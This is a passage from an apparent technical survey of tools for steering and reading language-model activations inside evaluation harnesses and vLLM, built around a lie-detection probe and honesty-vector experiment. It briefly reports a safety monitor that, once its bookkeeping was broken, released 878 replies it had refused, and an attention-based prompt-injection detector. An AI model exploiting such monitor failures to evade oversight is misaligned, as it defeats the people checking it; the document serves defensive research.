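Sometimes the researcher can get around the limit by splitting a dataset. For example, the honest-prompt and deceptive-prompt questions could become two tasks, each with its own run and steering file. This works if the groups are known in advance, but not if the vector should switch on when an agent receives a particular tool result, or switch off once the model has finished reasoning. Some vLLM plug-ins accept a different vector with each request, which makes the tool-result case possible.

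Sweeps also take many runs. Testing eight layers at five strengths means 40 steering files and 40 passes through every benchmark. Facing a similar problem in their own software, Yang and colleagues used all 500 of their target concepts for tests that need little compute, such as MMLU, with 20 questions per concept. They used only 50 concepts for tests that need more compute, such as math and instruction following.

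The other major gap is that `steered` changes activations without returning them. The saved samples contain the model's responses, so the researcher can see that the honesty vector made false answers less common, but can't apply the lie-detection probe to the same run. Inspect's Hugging Face provider can return activations but can't change them.

### Toolkits with their own benchmark runner

Some steering toolkits avoid these restrictions by including their own evaluation code. One is AI Steerability 360 (AISteer360), an open-source library from IBM. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) divides steering methods into four groups, by whether they change the prompt, the weights, the internal state or the way the model picks its output tokens. Users can combine methods into a pipeline, then compare pipelines on the same task.

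The toolkit uses a `UseCase` class instead of a harness's tasks. The developer writes one function in it to generate answers and another to score them. A `Benchmark` class runs the use case on each pipeline and can repeat it with different settings. Miehling and colleagues demonstrate this on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with PASTA, a method that increases the model's attention to chosen parts of the prompt. They varied PASTA's strength from 5 to 30 and measured how well the model followed instructions and how a separate reward model scored its replies. Strengths of around 10 to 15 worked best, and stronger settings made both scores worse.

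PASTA takes as input the words to emphasize, which differ from prompt to prompt. The `Benchmark` class can pass them in separately for each example, but the `steered` type can't. The toolkit also has a component called a gate, which controls whether a change is applied to the activations at each generation step. The three methods that Miehling and colleagues had built from the toolkit's components all kept the gate permanently open, but a developer could write a gate that opens or closes depending on the text so far.

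Researchers who use AISteer360 give up the harness's library of existing benchmarks, so they have to write the prompts, answer extraction and scoring for each new benchmark. Miehling and colleagues say that researchers should ideally check a steered model for damage on large benchmarks such as MMLU, but that Hugging Face generation is too slow for this to be practical at scale. They plan to support a vLLM plug-in. The `steered` type also depends on Hugging Face, so it has the same speed problem, but its MMLU task already exists.

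Those details can affect a score more than steering does. Cho and colleagues report that the same unsteered Gemma 2 2B scored 30.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in their main comparison and 14.0% when it generated its answer without constraints. In the main comparison, CorrSteer-A improved on the unsteered model by half a point. If one group measures the baseline in a common harness and another measures the steered model in its own software, a difference of this size can't be attributed to steering.

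## Reading and changing activations inside the vLLM engine

The local providers and the `steered` model type access activations by running models through Transformers or TransformerLens. vLLM can generate text roughly ten times as fast as Transformers, but it gets much of this speed by mixing requests together and merging operations, which both make activations hard to find. Several plug-ins now work around this, and one, vLLM-Lens, also connects to Inspect.

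### How vLLM's optimizations hide activations

vLLM works in steps, and each step is one forward pass for a whole batch of requests. A new request starts with prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, and then moves to decode, in which it generates one token per step. As *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) explains, the GPU reads the model's weights from memory once per step for all the requests together, so a larger batch spreads that cost more widely. Continuous batching keeps the batch full by letting requests join and leave between steps, instead of waiting for the longest reply as Transformers does.

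The batch therefore has no fixed layout. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which introduces a library for running probes on live traffic, explains that at each layer a hook receives one flat tensor of shape [T, d], where T is the number of tokens in the step and d is the length of an activation. The tensor has no separate dimension for requests. Suppose a step includes a 60-token prompt from request A, one new token from request B and a 200-token piece of a long prompt from request C. The tensor has 261 rows. Rows 0 to 59 belong to A, row 60 to B and rows 61 to 260 to C. In the next step A contributes only one row, so the rows for B and C shift to lower indices.

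If the rows of a request start at s, and vLLM has already processed c of its tokens, then row r holds the token at position

p = c + (r − s)

Both s and c can change at every step, so the hook's code has to look them up each time. A mistake here produces no error message. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, built a system that uses activations to block harmful replies in vLLM. They then deliberately broke its bookkeeping by storing the evidence by row instead of by request, and not clearing it when a new request took over a row. As a result, one of their policies changed 904 of its 1,704 decisions and released 878 replies it had previously refused.

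Hooks may also fail to run at all. A forward pass consists of many short GPU operations, called kernels, and the CPU can spend a significant part of the total time launching them one by one. *Foundry* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a CUDA graph, which records the whole sequence once and then launches it as a unit. Replaying the graph doesn't run the model's Python code, so it skips any Python hooks. Turning the graphs off, which puts vLLM in eager mode, restores the hooks but makes inference much slower. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, Zhang and colleagues' system kept only 35% to 49% of vLLM's normal throughput with a Python hook, compared with at least 96% when they built the copying operation into the graph itself.

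Attention patterns are harder to get than activations because vLLM never stores them in full. For a text of L tokens, each attention head (one of several parallel attention computations in a layer) compares every token with the ones before it, which gives an L × L matrix. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads across its 32 layers. At 8,000 tokens, their matrices would hold about 65 billion numbers and take up 131 GB at two bytes each. Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention calculate the result in small blocks and discard each block's scores. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for vLLM that can read the residual stream, the MLP activations, and the queries and keys (the vectors that attention compares), but not the attention scores, which would require changes to the kernels.

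Fusion also makes it easy to read the residual stream incorrectly. In Llama-family models, vLLM postpones the last addition in each layer so that it can combine it with the next layer's normalization. The layer returns two tensors, the MLP's output and the residual stream before that output is added. According to Khatri, a simple hook that takes the first tensor gets only the MLP output, which has the same shape as the residual stream. The hook has to add the two tensors and keep its own copy, because a later kernel overwrites both.

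Large models add another complication because vLLM has to divide them among several GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits every layer, so each GPU computes part of the attention and MLP results. The GPUs then sum their parts in an all-reduce, which leaves each with a complete copy of the residual stream. The attention heads stay divided, so no single GPU has all the queries and keys. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs, possibly in different machines, so a probe that uses layers 16 and 48 may have to collect activations from two GPUs.

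vLLM typically runs one worker process per GPU, often separate from the process that contains the researcher's script. The script then has no model object to attach a hook to. It has to install code in the workers and retrieve the results from them. Khatri's library lets a probe stop a reply partway through, but when the engine runs in its own process, the library has to fetch activations from the workers after each step, which can delay the decision by a step.

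With prefix caching, vLLM saves the keys and values from the beginning of one prompt and reuses them for later prompts that begin the same way, so it doesn't compute activations for those tokens again. If a benchmark gives every question the same system prompt, many of the activations that a researcher expects could be missing.

### How vLLM-Lens handles a request

To use the UK AI Security Institute's vLLM-Lens, developed by Alan Cooney, a researcher puts `vllm-lens/` before the model's name and can otherwise run tasks as with Inspect's ordinary vLLM provider. To get activations for the lie-detection experiment, the researcher also adds a setting to the generate call:

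```python
config = GenerateConfig(extra_body={
    "extra_args": {"output_residual_stream": [16]}
})
```

The list specifies which layers to capture, whereas the Hugging Face provider returns every layer. For the 110-token exchange described earlier, one layer takes about 0.9 MB at 16-bit precision, and all 33 entries take almost 30 MB.

The plug-in intercepts the call and reads the extra arguments before vLLM processes it. If the workers don't have hooks yet, the plug-in installs them through a worker extension, which is vLLM's way of adding methods to its worker processes. It also sends any steering vectors directly to the workers.

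During each forward pass, the hooks have to find the rows that belong to each request. According to the *vLLM-lens* documentation, they do this by reading `req_ids`, vLLM's internal list of the requests in the batch, and `query_start_loc`, its internal list of the boundaries between them. For the step with requests A, B and C, the boundaries would be [0, 60, 61, 261]. In a single pass, the hook for layer 16 can then copy rows 0 to 59 for A, add a steering vector to row 60 for B, and leave C's rows unchanged.

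When tensor parallelism splits a model across GPUs, the plug-in steers activations on every GPU but captures them from only one. All the GPUs hold the same residual stream after the all-reduce, so reading one copy is enough. Steering has to change every copy, because otherwise the next layer would combine partial results calculated from different inputs.

The worker moves the captured activations from the GPU to ordinary memory, compresses them losslessly and keeps them until the reply is complete. vLLM's scheduler often runs a few tokens past the end of a reply and then discards them, so the plug-in trims the activations to match. The Inspect provider then decodes the activations and stores them in `metadata["activations"]` on the `ModelOutput`.

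### The published lie-detection scorer

The developers' example scorer takes a probe and a layer number, 21 by default. It sends the finished conversation back to the model and requests one more token along with the activations at that layer, instead of using activations from the original reply. The model has to process the conversation to produce that token, so the response also includes activations for the conversation's tokens. The scorer ignores the new token, runs the probe on every activation and returns the average result as the sample's score.

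This approach works with any solver, since the task doesn't need to request activations while the model is answering. It also takes fairly little compute, because prefill handles many tokens in one pass. But the average includes the system prompt and the question. In the lie-detection experiment, the probe might react to the wording of the deceptive system prompt and so score the two conditions differently even if the model answered honestly in both. The developers say that they included all tokens for simplicity, and that researchers would more typically apply a probe to some of the generated tokens.

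The second call also formats the conversation again. If the chat template leaves out the model's earlier reasoning, the probe runs on different text from what the model produced. A researcher can avoid this by putting `extra_body` in the task's generation settings, so that the graded reply comes with its activations. The scorer can then read them from `state.output.metadata` without a second call, though it must still find where the reply begins.

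The example function also needs its arguments reordered. It lists `layer`, which has a default value, before `probe`, which has none, and Python doesn't allow that.

### Choosing a steering vector for each request

A `SteeringVector` object describes one intervention. It contains the vector, the layers at which to add it, a scale, a list of token positions and a `norm_match` option, which presumably rescales the vector to the length of the activation it is added to. The researcher puts one or more of these objects in the request's `apply_steering_vectors` list.

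The documentation demonstrates this with an activation oracle. The oracle's prompt has a placeholder token at a known position. The `SteeringVector` adds a captured activation at that position in one chosen layer, and the oracle generates an answer of up to 50 tokens. The request also specifies a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that turns the original model into the oracle. One copy of the original model can therefore answer benchmark questions and act as the oracle, even within the same batch.

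With this control over each request, an Inspect solver could read the result of an agent's tool call and add the honesty vector only to the next generate call. A sweep over layers and strengths would still require a set of answers for each combination, but one loaded model could generate them all, along with the unsteered baseline.

Steering and capture use separate keys in the same dictionary, so a single request should be able to do both. The researcher could then apply the lie-detection probe to a steered reply, which neither the `steered` type nor Inspect's Hugging Face provider allows. The captured activation at the steered layer may or may not include the added vector. The researcher can easily test this by sending one prompt with and without steering and comparing the first prompt activations.

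A list of positions works for a placeholder whose location the researcher knows in advance, but not for a vector that should switch on when the model writes a particular word. For that case, *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a steering framework built on vLLM, with triggers that depend on the token, its position or whether the model is in prefill or decode. Several vectors can act in the same request, with rules for what happens when they apply at the same position.

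Xu and colleagues also measured the cost of steering. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on math problems on a single A6000 GPU, using vectors of zeros so that every setting would produce replies of the same length. With continuous batching and replies of up to 2,048 tokens, throughput was:

| Setting | Tokens per second | Change from plain vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vLLM | 7,563 | |
| One layer steered | 7,244 | −4.2% |
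| All 28 layers steered | 7,074 | −6.5% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 6,854 | −9.4% |
| pyreft, all layers | 653 | −91% |
| repeng, all layers | 317 | −96% |

When steering all layers, EasySteer was 10.8 and 22.3 times faster than the last two tools, which use Transformers. Nearly all of that advantage comes from batching. With one request at a time, EasySteer generated 57 tokens per second and repeng 35, making EasySteer only 1.6 times faster. A benchmark with thousands of independent questions can take full advantage of vLLM, but a single agent that waits for each reply before making the next call will gain much less.

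### How fast is vLLM-Lens?

The vLLM-Lens developers compared it with three other tools by generating 1,000 completions for prompts from the Alpaca dataset. They ran OPT-30B, an older open model from Meta, on one GPU and captured the residual stream at one layer for every token. For Transformers and TransformerLens, they started with a batch size of 512 and halved it until the run fitted in memory.

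vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as version 0.6.3 of nnsight's vLLM mode and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without any capture. These ratios imply that nnsight, despite using vLLM, was slower than Transformers. The engine alone evidently doesn't guarantee speed, since a tool can lose the advantage in the way it handles activations.

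The developers acknowledge that they may have biased the results by running the comparison on Isambard, the cluster on which they had optimized their own tool. They followed the other tools' documentation but mostly kept the default settings, and an expert user might have got better results. They also think that most of nnsight's slowness came from problems that a later development version fixed. In a provisional test, that version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. The figure of 10.6 therefore applies to one release of nnsight and shouldn't be used to choose between the tools today.

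The 20% performance loss may not carry over to other models either. Zhang and colleagues measured a much larger loss, of more than half, for a Python hook. A likely reason for the difference is that the model here was larger, so each forward pass took longer and the time spent launching kernels and running Python code mattered less. Capturing more layers would also mean moving more data. But the test may understate the benefit for work that mixes steered, probed and ordinary requests, which vLLM-Lens can run in one batch.

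The developers then tested larger models on machines with four H100 GPUs each. The task was to evaluate three lie-detection probes on the 371 samples of a role-playing dataset. The last column is the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Pipeline × tensor split | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1 × 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
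| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 4 | 1 × 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 4 × 4 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 | 20 | 5 × 4 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4 × 4 | 4:26 | 71 |

A researcher with 16 such GPUs can therefore test a probe on a trillion-parameter model in less than five minutes. The table doesn't show how vLLM-Lens compares with other software at this scale. The developers tried nnsight's vLLM mode across several machines, but it ran out of memory when running small models on more than about 100 samples.

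The plug-in's main limitation is that it only reads and changes the residual stream. It has no option for MLP activations, queries, keys or attention patterns, and according to the documentation, users who need other hooks should edit the source code. In May 2026, the Python package index listed two releases, version 1.0.0 from March 13 and version 1.1.0 from April 14 (PyPI, 2026). The documentation for version 1.1.0 still describes this limitation. vLLM has changed considerably since then, so it is worth testing the plug-in on a few samples with the intended vLLM version before a long run.

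### vLLM Hook

IBM's vLLM Hook captures a wider range of data. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the November 2026 version, which has separate components for capturing hidden states, capturing queries and keys, and steering. A JSON configuration file specifies the layers, heads and token positions. Steering settings go in the same file, but a request can override them.

The queries and keys offer a way around fused attention. Once the plug-in has saved them for a particular head, it can recalculate that head's attention weights after the run as

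A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where the rows of Q and K are the query and key vectors, d is their length, and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, after masking out later tokens. This is practical when a method needs a few heads. One of the plug-in's examples looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text that a model processes. It uses 41 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model, and saves queries only for the last token. If those heads pay little attention to the original instructions, the prompt may contain an attack.

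Version 1 builds its capture and steering operations into vLLM's CUDA graphs by default, so it can avoid the slowdown of eager mode. Ko and colleagues say that the remaining slowdown in decoding is small. The available timings come from slides for the earlier version. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) report that detecting prompt injections with that version increased the running time by no more than 9%. Their steering run on Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, took about 2.7 seconds in vLLM with or without steering, compared with 25.1 seconds for steering in Transformers. These are single timings of short demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of how much a full benchmark would slow down.

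The plug-in works with vLLM's server and comes with its own Python client. To get its results into an Inspect log, a researcher would have to write a custom provider that calls this client and copies the captured data into the output's metadata. This setup could support experiments that vLLM-Lens can't, especially on attention.

### vLLM's own hidden-state extraction

Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has also been able to save hidden states without a plug-in. Its developers added the feature for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Some draft models take the main model's hidden states as input, so training them requires many of these states.

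Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the extraction feature reuses vLLM's existing code for passing hidden states to a draft model and for exporting the cache of keys and values. The feature adds a dummy draft model that doesn't predict anything and only writes the hidden states it receives into its own cache. A connector then saves that cache to disk. This design lets vLLM allocate memory for the hidden states and track which request they belong to in the same way as for the ordinary cache.

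The feature writes files because the data would be impractical to send in a normal response. In Schmitt-Ulms's example, the hidden states from four layers of Qwen3-8B for a sequence of 8,000 tokens take up 268 MB at 16-bit precision. The response contains only the path to a file with the token IDs and hidden states.

At launch, the feature saved only the prompt's hidden states. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* guide now includes an `include_output_tokens` option, which saves the reply's hidden states too. Users still have to choose the layers when they start the server and can't change them between requests. The guide also says to turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts across several steps. Turning it off may slow a benchmark with long prompts, even if the saved files are small.

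An Inspect task can request the output tokens through `extra_body`, but the file path comes back in a vLLM-specific part of the response. A custom provider could copy the path into the metadata, or a solver could give each sample its own path in advance so that the scorer can open the file later. The server accepts such custom paths only if its owner has enabled `allow_custom_save_path`, which vLLM recommends only for trusted clients because it lets them write files anywhere on the server. Either way, the harness needs access to the server's disk.

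IBM has measured its own tool, vLLM Hook, against vLLM's native extraction feature. IBM's *vLLM.hook* page says that the two produce numerically equivalent values for all tokens, but that the native feature leaves less GPU memory for serving requests. When a probe needs only the last token, vLLM Hook is also faster, and its delay doesn't grow with prompt length.

DMI, the tool from Yu and colleagues, captures more data than vLLM's feature by placing copying operations at many points inside the model. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* reports that, on Qwen3-4B, vLLM's feature captured 37 hidden-state tensors per request, while DMI captured data at about 438 points in each forward pass. DMI captured about 13 times as much data per token. According to ProjectDMX's *DMI* page, its extraction overhead was still 15 to 17 times lower at batch sizes of 16 to 32. The test covered only prefill.

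Yu and colleagues attribute DMI's low overhead to a separate memory buffer on the GPU, which lets the model keep running while the data moves to the CPU. They measured a slowdown of 0.4% to 6.8% for offline batches and about 6% for a moderately busy server. DMI can drop some requests' data when the connection between GPU and CPU is too slow. Dropping data is reasonable for monitoring, but an evaluation needs the setting that waits for the transfer, since missing activations would leave some answers without probe scores.

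Yu and colleagues also found that reading activations can slightly change the model's output. A capture point can prevent the compiler from merging the operations on either side of it, which changes the rounding. At 16-bit precision, capturing queries or keys altered the output of Qwen3-0.6B, while capturing the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical.

### glassbox

glassbox computes summaries of attention instead of saving activations. A vLLM blog post introduces it as a plug-in that implements ideas from research on attention, including work by Red Hat's AI safety team. Its basic method avoids forming the matrix of raw attention scores, S = QKᵀ. To multiply S by a vector v, it calculates

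Sv = Q(Kᵀv)

from right to left. For 8,000 tokens and a head with 128-entry queries and keys, this takes about 2 million multiplications, while S itself would have 64 million entries. By repeating such products, glassbox estimates the largest singular values of S, which measure the strength of its main patterns. A large ratio between the top two means that a single pattern dominates. Other features measure how strongly each token attends to itself and how asymmetric the attention is.

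In the post's example, OPT-125m, a very small model, generates 64 tokens. Between steps 16 and 64, the ratio in one head of layer 3 fell from 12.2 to 5.1, so attention became less concentrated. In layer 7 it rose from 1.2 to 2.1. The author interprets the first change as a response to more varied text, but the example uses only one prompt and includes no comparison with known errors or lies. The author planned to test whether the features predict failures, and had not yet measured the overhead. Users can limit the overhead by choosing the heads and computing each feature only every 32 or 64 steps.

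glassbox writes its results to a JSONL file, separate from the model's responses. A harness could run a benchmark on the server as usual, but the researcher would have to match the file's contents to the samples afterward. Its summaries are also no substitute for the hidden states that a lie-detection probe takes as input.

### Calling these tools from a harness

The measured costs below come from different models, hardware and amounts of captured data, so they don't provide a ranking.

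| Tool | What it reads | What it can change | Measured cost | Use from a harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Residual stream, per request | About 20% slower than vLLM | Includes an Inspect provider |
| EasySteer | Hidden states; expert-routing scores in some models | The same, per request, with triggers | 4–19% lower throughput in batches | Needs a custom provider |
| vLLM Hook | Hidden states, queries and keys | Hidden states, per request | Up to 9% longer for attention monitoring | Needs a custom provider |
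| Native extraction | Hidden states at layers fixed at startup | Nothing | Only relative figures | Through `extra_body` and files on disk |
| DMI | Most internal tensors, except attention patterns | Nothing | 0.4–6.8% offline; about 6% online | Needs code to match stored data to samples |
| glassbox | Summaries of attention | Nothing | None published | Needs code to match its log to samples |
| Undercurrent | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | Nothing, but can stop a reply | Not measured on GPUs | Reference server returns probe results |

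For the lie-detection experiment, vLLM-Lens requires the least additional work, since the probe and the honesty vector both use the residual stream. vLLM Hook is a better choice if the hypothesis concerns particular attention heads. Native extraction suits collecting a large set of activations to train the probe, because it is part of vLLM and doesn't depend on outside developers to update it when the engine changes.

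That dependence causes practical problems for the plug-ins. Undercurrent accepts only version 0.28 of vLLM and uses the engine's V1 model runner, the component that prepares and executes each forward pass. vLLM Hook v1 requires the V2 runner. A researcher may therefore be unable to use both tools in one running server, and upgrading vLLM to support a new model can break an existing experiment. Anyone who wants to repeat a run needs the vLLM and plug-in versions recorded with its results.

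These tools also leave out gradients, so attribution patching still requires a copy of the model in ordinary PyTorch.

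## nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The vLLM plug-ins offer a fixed set of options, such as choosing a layer to save or a vector to add, but some experiments need to make a decision during the forward pass. *OrigaMI* (2026), which introduces a system for serving models together with interpretability programs, gives the example of conditional steering, in which a test at one layer determines whether to add a vector at a later layer of the same forward pass. A plug-in developer could add an option for this method, but new methods may need further options.

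nnsight, the library underneath nnterp, has no such menu. The researcher writes ordinary Python code, and nnsight runs it in the middle of the forward pass. The same team at Northeastern University also operates the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs this code on large hosted models.

### A trace, step by step

Suppose the researcher wants to add an honesty vector only when the lie-detection probe gives a high score. With the probe's `w` and `b` and the vector `v` already on the GPU, the code is:

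```python
model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct",
                      device_map="auto", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(prompt):
    h = model.model.layers[15].output[0, -1]
    p = torch.sigmoid(h @ w + b).save()
    if p > 0.8:
        model.model.layers[20].output[0, -1] += 4 * v
    logits = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].save()
```

According to NNsight's guide, the library captures the indented block's source code, skips the block, and compiles the code into a function. It then starts the forward pass and runs the function in a separate worker thread. Otherwise, Python would run the block line by line before the model had processed the prompt.

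The function's first line needs the output of layer 15, so the worker thread waits until the model reaches that layer. A PyTorch hook then passes the output tensor to the worker and pauses the model. The worker computes the probe score from actual tensor values, so an ordinary `if` works. If the score is above 0.8, the worker waits for layer 20 to run, then changes that layer's output before the model continues. Otherwise it goes straight to the last line and waits for the logits.

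nnsight discards everything the block computed except the values marked with `.save()`. Here `p` and `logits` are still available afterward, but `h` isn't.

Code within a block has to follow the order of the forward pass. If it requests layer 15 and then layer 5, the second request can't succeed because layer 5 has already run. nnsight then raises an `OutOfOrderError`, or in some cases the program hangs.

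Setting up a trace takes about 0.3 milliseconds, and each access to a module adds 0.03 to 0.2 milliseconds. These delays are negligible for a model of this size. They become noticeable only when a script opens a separate trace for every layer of a small model, and the guide recommends putting such reads in one trace.

For replies of several tokens, `model.generate` replaces `model.trace`, and a loop over `tracer.iter[:]` repeats the code at each generation step. Because the loop has no set end, it is still waiting for another step when the model stops, and nnsight skips any code after the loop with only a warning. The guide's solution is to put that code in a separate block, as the provider sketch near the end of this section does.

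nnsight can also compute gradients, which the vLLM plug-ins leave out. Inside a `with loss.backward():` block, the researcher can read the gradient of any activation saved from the forward pass. The order is now reversed, so layer 15's gradient has to come before layer 5's. This is enough for attribution patching.

`.source` gives access to values that aren't the output of any module, such as attention weights, by adding hooks to the individual operations in a module's code. The guide's example for attention patterns seems to contain an error. It saves the attention function's first output, but the function's source code, shown elsewhere in the guide, returns the attention result first and the weights second.

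### Activation patching in one forward pass

To patch an activation from the honest run into the deceptive run, the researcher needs two prompts in the same trace. Each goes in its own `invoke` block:

```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    barrier = tracer.barrier(2)

    with tracer.invoke(honest_prompt):
        h = model.model.layers[15].output[:, -1, :]
        barrier()
        honest = model.lm_head.output[:, -1].save()

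    with tracer.invoke(deceptive_prompt):
        barrier()
        model.model.layers[15].output[:, -1, :] = h
        patched = model.lm_head.output[:, -1].save()

    with tracer.invoke(deceptive_prompt):
        deceptive = model.lm_head.output[:, -1].save()
```

nnsight combines the three prompts into one batch and gives each block its own worker thread. In every block, `output` refers only to that prompt's part of the batch. The third block provides the unpatched baseline.

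The barrier is necessary because the first two blocks use the same layer. Workers run one at a time, in the order their blocks appear. The first worker starts, then stops to wait for layer 15. The second starts next, and without a barrier it would try to use `h` before the first had obtained it, causing a `NameError`. The call `tracer.barrier(2)` makes two workers wait until both have reached the barrier, by which time `h` exists.

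NDIF's package page for *nnsight* 0.6.2 has an example that shares an embedding layer's output between two blocks without a barrier. Under the guide's rule this should fail, so anyone who adapts the example should add a barrier.

After the trace, the researcher subtracts the logit of the false answer from that of the true one in each run. If the difference is 4 in the honest run, −2 in the deceptive run and 1 in the patched run, the effect of the patch is

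(1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5

so this one activation restores half of the honest preference. The index −1 selects the last token, which is the right one only if the tokenizer pads shorter prompts on the left. With older versions of Transformers, in which Llama layers return a tuple, the researcher also has to write `output[0]` or use Dumas's nnterp.

### The intervention graph in the original paper

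Many descriptions of nnsight, including its own paper, explain a different mechanism. That paper, *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), presented a version in which the code in a trace worked with placeholders called proxies instead of real tensors. Each operation on a proxy added a node to an intervention graph. Nothing ran until the block ended, when nnsight combined this graph with the model's own computation.

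Both graphs consist of values and operations. A getter takes a value vᵢ from the model to an operation a′ⱼ in the researcher's graph, and a setter takes a result v′ₖ from that graph back to an operation aₗ in the model. The graph is valid only if, for every getter and setter, no path leads

from aₗ to vᵢ, or from v′ₖ to a′ⱼ

This rule prevents loops. If an experiment read layer 20 and used the value to change layer 10, layer 20 would depend on itself. The rule has to apply separately to each connected part of the researcher's graph, because otherwise it would prohibit an experiment that steers layer 10 and only records layer 20. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' opening example similarly sets three MLP neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 and saves the model's output. Setting the neurons changes the completion of "The truth is the" to "lie".

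A graph is easy to store and send to another machine, and a server can check every operation in it before running anything. But a proxy had no value while Python was building the graph, so an ordinary `if` couldn't depend on an activation, and users needed `nnsight.cond()` instead. In June 2025 NDIF (2025) announced a prerelease of version 0.5, which can run any code in a trace, with "no more proxies". The worker threads described above replaced them. The ordering rule now takes the place of the acyclic rule, because code that has received layer 20's output can no longer change layer 10 in the same pass.

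### Running the same code inside vLLM

nnsight's `VLLM` class uses vLLM as the engine instead of Transformers. The worker processes hold the model, so the researcher's code has to go to them. NDIF's technical documentation describes the path. In the researcher's script, nnsight creates an empty copy of the model, with the structure but no weights, so that names such as `layers[15]` refer to something. It converts the captured code to bytes and attaches them to the request's sampling parameters, which vLLM already sends to its workers along with the prompt.

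A modified model runner in each worker unpacks the code and runs it during the forward pass, after the model calculates the logits, and after vLLM samples a token. When the reply is complete, the engine calls the workers once more so that the code can use the final output. The workers then collect the saved values and remove that request's code.

The runner also has to track each request through vLLM's changing batch. vLLM's normal extension points give access only to the final logits, as Khatri points out, so nnsight's runner keeps its own list of batch groups. Before running a request's code, it extracts that request's rows from vLLM's flat tensor, and afterward it puts them back with any changes.

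Tensor parallelism needs another step because it splits some tensors across GPUs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector inside each MLP has 14,336 entries. With two GPUs, each holds 7,168 of them, so code that changes neuron 8,929 would find no entry with that index on either GPU. nnsight first gathers the pieces so that every GPU has the full vector. It then runs the researcher's code on every GPU and splits the result again, and each GPU continues with its own part. Because each GPU runs the code separately, an intervention that adds random noise should use a fixed seed, or the copies of the vector may differ.

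*vLLM-lens* doesn't need this step because it handles only the residual stream. Gathering gives nnsight access to more of the model but requires extra communication.

According to NDIF's *Releases* (2026), version 0.5.13 in December 2025 included a complete rewrite of the vLLM mode, with support for tensor parallelism. The next version, in January 2026, added support for prompts that are already token IDs. It also offered vLLM as an optional dependency, requiring vLLM 0.12 or later and one specific version of Triton, a compiler for GPU code.

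Traces aren't fully interchangeable between the two modes. nnsight wraps whatever implementation the engine uses, so code that reads `layers[15].output` from a Llama model must add the layer's two tensors together in vLLM but must not do so in Transformers. Traces that compute gradients still need the Transformers mode.

### Sending the code to NDIF

For models too large for the researcher's own hardware, the change to the code is small. The researcher creates the `LanguageModel` without `dispatch=True`, so it takes up no GPU memory, and adds `remote=True` to the trace. nnsight then sends the code to NDIF, which reports each stage of the request:

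| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RECEIVED | NDIF has checked the user's API key |
| QUEUED | The request is waiting for its model |
| DISPATCHED | NDIF has passed the request to the running model |
| RUNNING | The researcher's code is running |
| LOG | The code has printed something |
| COMPLETED | The results are ready to download |

The server returns only saved values. A common mistake is to create a list before the trace and append activations to it inside the trace. The server fills its own copy, so the list on the researcher's computer stays empty. The researcher has to create and save the list inside the trace.

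What the code saves also determines the size of the download. In Llama 3.1 405B, each activation has 16,384 entries, or 33 KB at 16-bit precision. For 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, the activations from a single layer would be 33 GB. If the code applies the probe on the server and saves one score per token, the download would be about 2 MB.

Each request normally waits in the queue separately. A session bundles several traces into one request, and later traces can use values from earlier ones without saving them. The code below patches the last token at each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers in turn. `t` and `f` are the token IDs of the true and false answers.

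```python
with model.session(remote=True):
    diffs = list().save()
    with model.trace(honest_prompt):
        clean = []
        for layer in model.model.layers:
            clean.append(layer.output[:, -1, :])
    for i in range(32):
        with model.trace(deceptive_prompt):
            model.model.layers[i].output[:, -1, :] = clean[i]
            z = model.lm_head.output[0, -1]
            diffs.append((z[t] - z[f]).cpu())
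```

The session waits in the queue once, runs 33 forward passes, and returns 32 numbers. It needs no barrier because the honest run finishes before the first patched run begins.

### Shared models and restrictions on users' code

On an ordinary research cluster, each user reserves GPUs and loads a model onto them. NDIF keeps models loaded and lets many users send short jobs to the same copy. Some of these jobs take only a fraction of a second, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. For very large models, NDIF uses tensor parallelism and, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain on their paper's project page, gathers the results from all the GPUs before returning them.

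If users who share a model could run any code on it, one who overwrote a weight matrix would change everyone else's results. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast NDIF with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model, so each of them needs a separate copy. In the 2024 design, NDIF prevented direct access to the weights and accepted only whitelisted operations. Users could still simulate a change to the weights by changing the activations those weights produced.

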